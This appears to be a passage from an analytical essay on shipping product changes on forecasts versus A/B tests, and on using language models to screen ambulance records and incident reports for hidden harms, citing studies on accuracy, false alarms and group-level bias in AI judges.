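Software companies have far more data, because they routinely run A/B tests, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Some would like to skip these tests and approve changes on a forecast alone. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a paper from Spotify, warns that a company that does this no longer learns how the approved changes turned out, so it cannot tell if its forecasts get worse. The company can fix this by still running A/B tests on a random share of the approved changes. Schultzberg also applied an approval rule to 183 past experiments from the news site Upworthy. The forecasts predicted the results so weakly that the rule sent every change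 to an A/B test.

Forecasts by AI agents have not been much better in this setting. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) had 1,000 agents, each modelled on a real customer, predict the results of marketing experiments. They got the direction right in 70% of 67 comparisons, but forecasts containing no information would have scored between 57% and 69%.

### Reading reports and records with AI

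In the ambulance case, people could read 640 reports in a few days. The early districts produce 67,000 ambulance records in a year, which is too many for people to read but not for language models. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* describes one system that cut a review of about 9,000 patients' charts from nine weeks to ten minutes.

Free text is worth reading because the codes attached to it are often wrong. For *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care*, researchers reread 388 incident reports that staff had coded as "no harm", all about injected medicines for dying patients. In 107 of them (28%), the text described physical or psychological harm that a scan of the codes would have missed.

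False alarms are the main difficulty. The oncology review also describes a system that detected about 95% of the side effects in patients' notes and correctly cleared about 94% of the records without one. Because side effects were rare, only about 15% of its alerts were right. Births before arrival are even rarer. A model with the same accuracy on ambulance records would find about 53 of the 56 in the early districts and raise about 4,000 false alarms. Comparing early and late districts would not help much, because their false alarm counts would typically differ by about 90 by chance, and the plan added only about 23 births before arrival.

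Pedersen and colleagues did better with a simple search. They selected Danish records that had a childbirth code or contained words such as "midwife", then read all 9,987 by hand. About one in 12 involved a birth. But they knew what they were looking for. A language model may be most useful for suggesting what to look for, by sorting the records into themes without a fixed list. A narrower search can then count the cases. *Beyond the report* used AI in roughly this way on 400 reports of incidents in maternity care. The sorting produced ten topics, and the subthemes included problems with transferring patients. The study does not show how many harms such sorting misses.

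Most published tests measure how well models find what someone has already defined. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) reviewed 83 studies up to March 2026 and found that models were fairly reliable at extracting named side effects from text but weaker at judging whether a drug had caused them. Most of the studies used old data, and few tested a model in daily work. In *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* (2026), a model extracted side effects with 95.1% accuracy, and its most common mistake was missing one.

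*PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 5,074 realistic but artificial hospital incidents. The models had to decide whether each incident belonged to one of the 29 types that hospitals in Minnesota must report, and could ask for missing facts. The best model gave the right verdict in 95.3% of cases. Models were worse at recognising incidents that the rules did not clearly cover. On a scale where 100 means no misses and no false alarms, the best score was 79.7, and GPT-5 scored only 12.8. This second result is more relevant to an auditor looking for unforeseen harms, though newer models would probably score higher.

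An auditor also has to check that the model is equally accurate for both groups of districts. Schultzberg shows that if an AI judge is more accurate for one group than the other, the difference can make a harmful change look beneficial, and more data will not correct the error. If the new dispatch software writes fuller notes than the old, for example, the model would find more problems in the early districts even if patients there were no worse off. The auditor could have people read a few hundred random records from each group, including ones the model classified as harmless, to see how much it misses in each.
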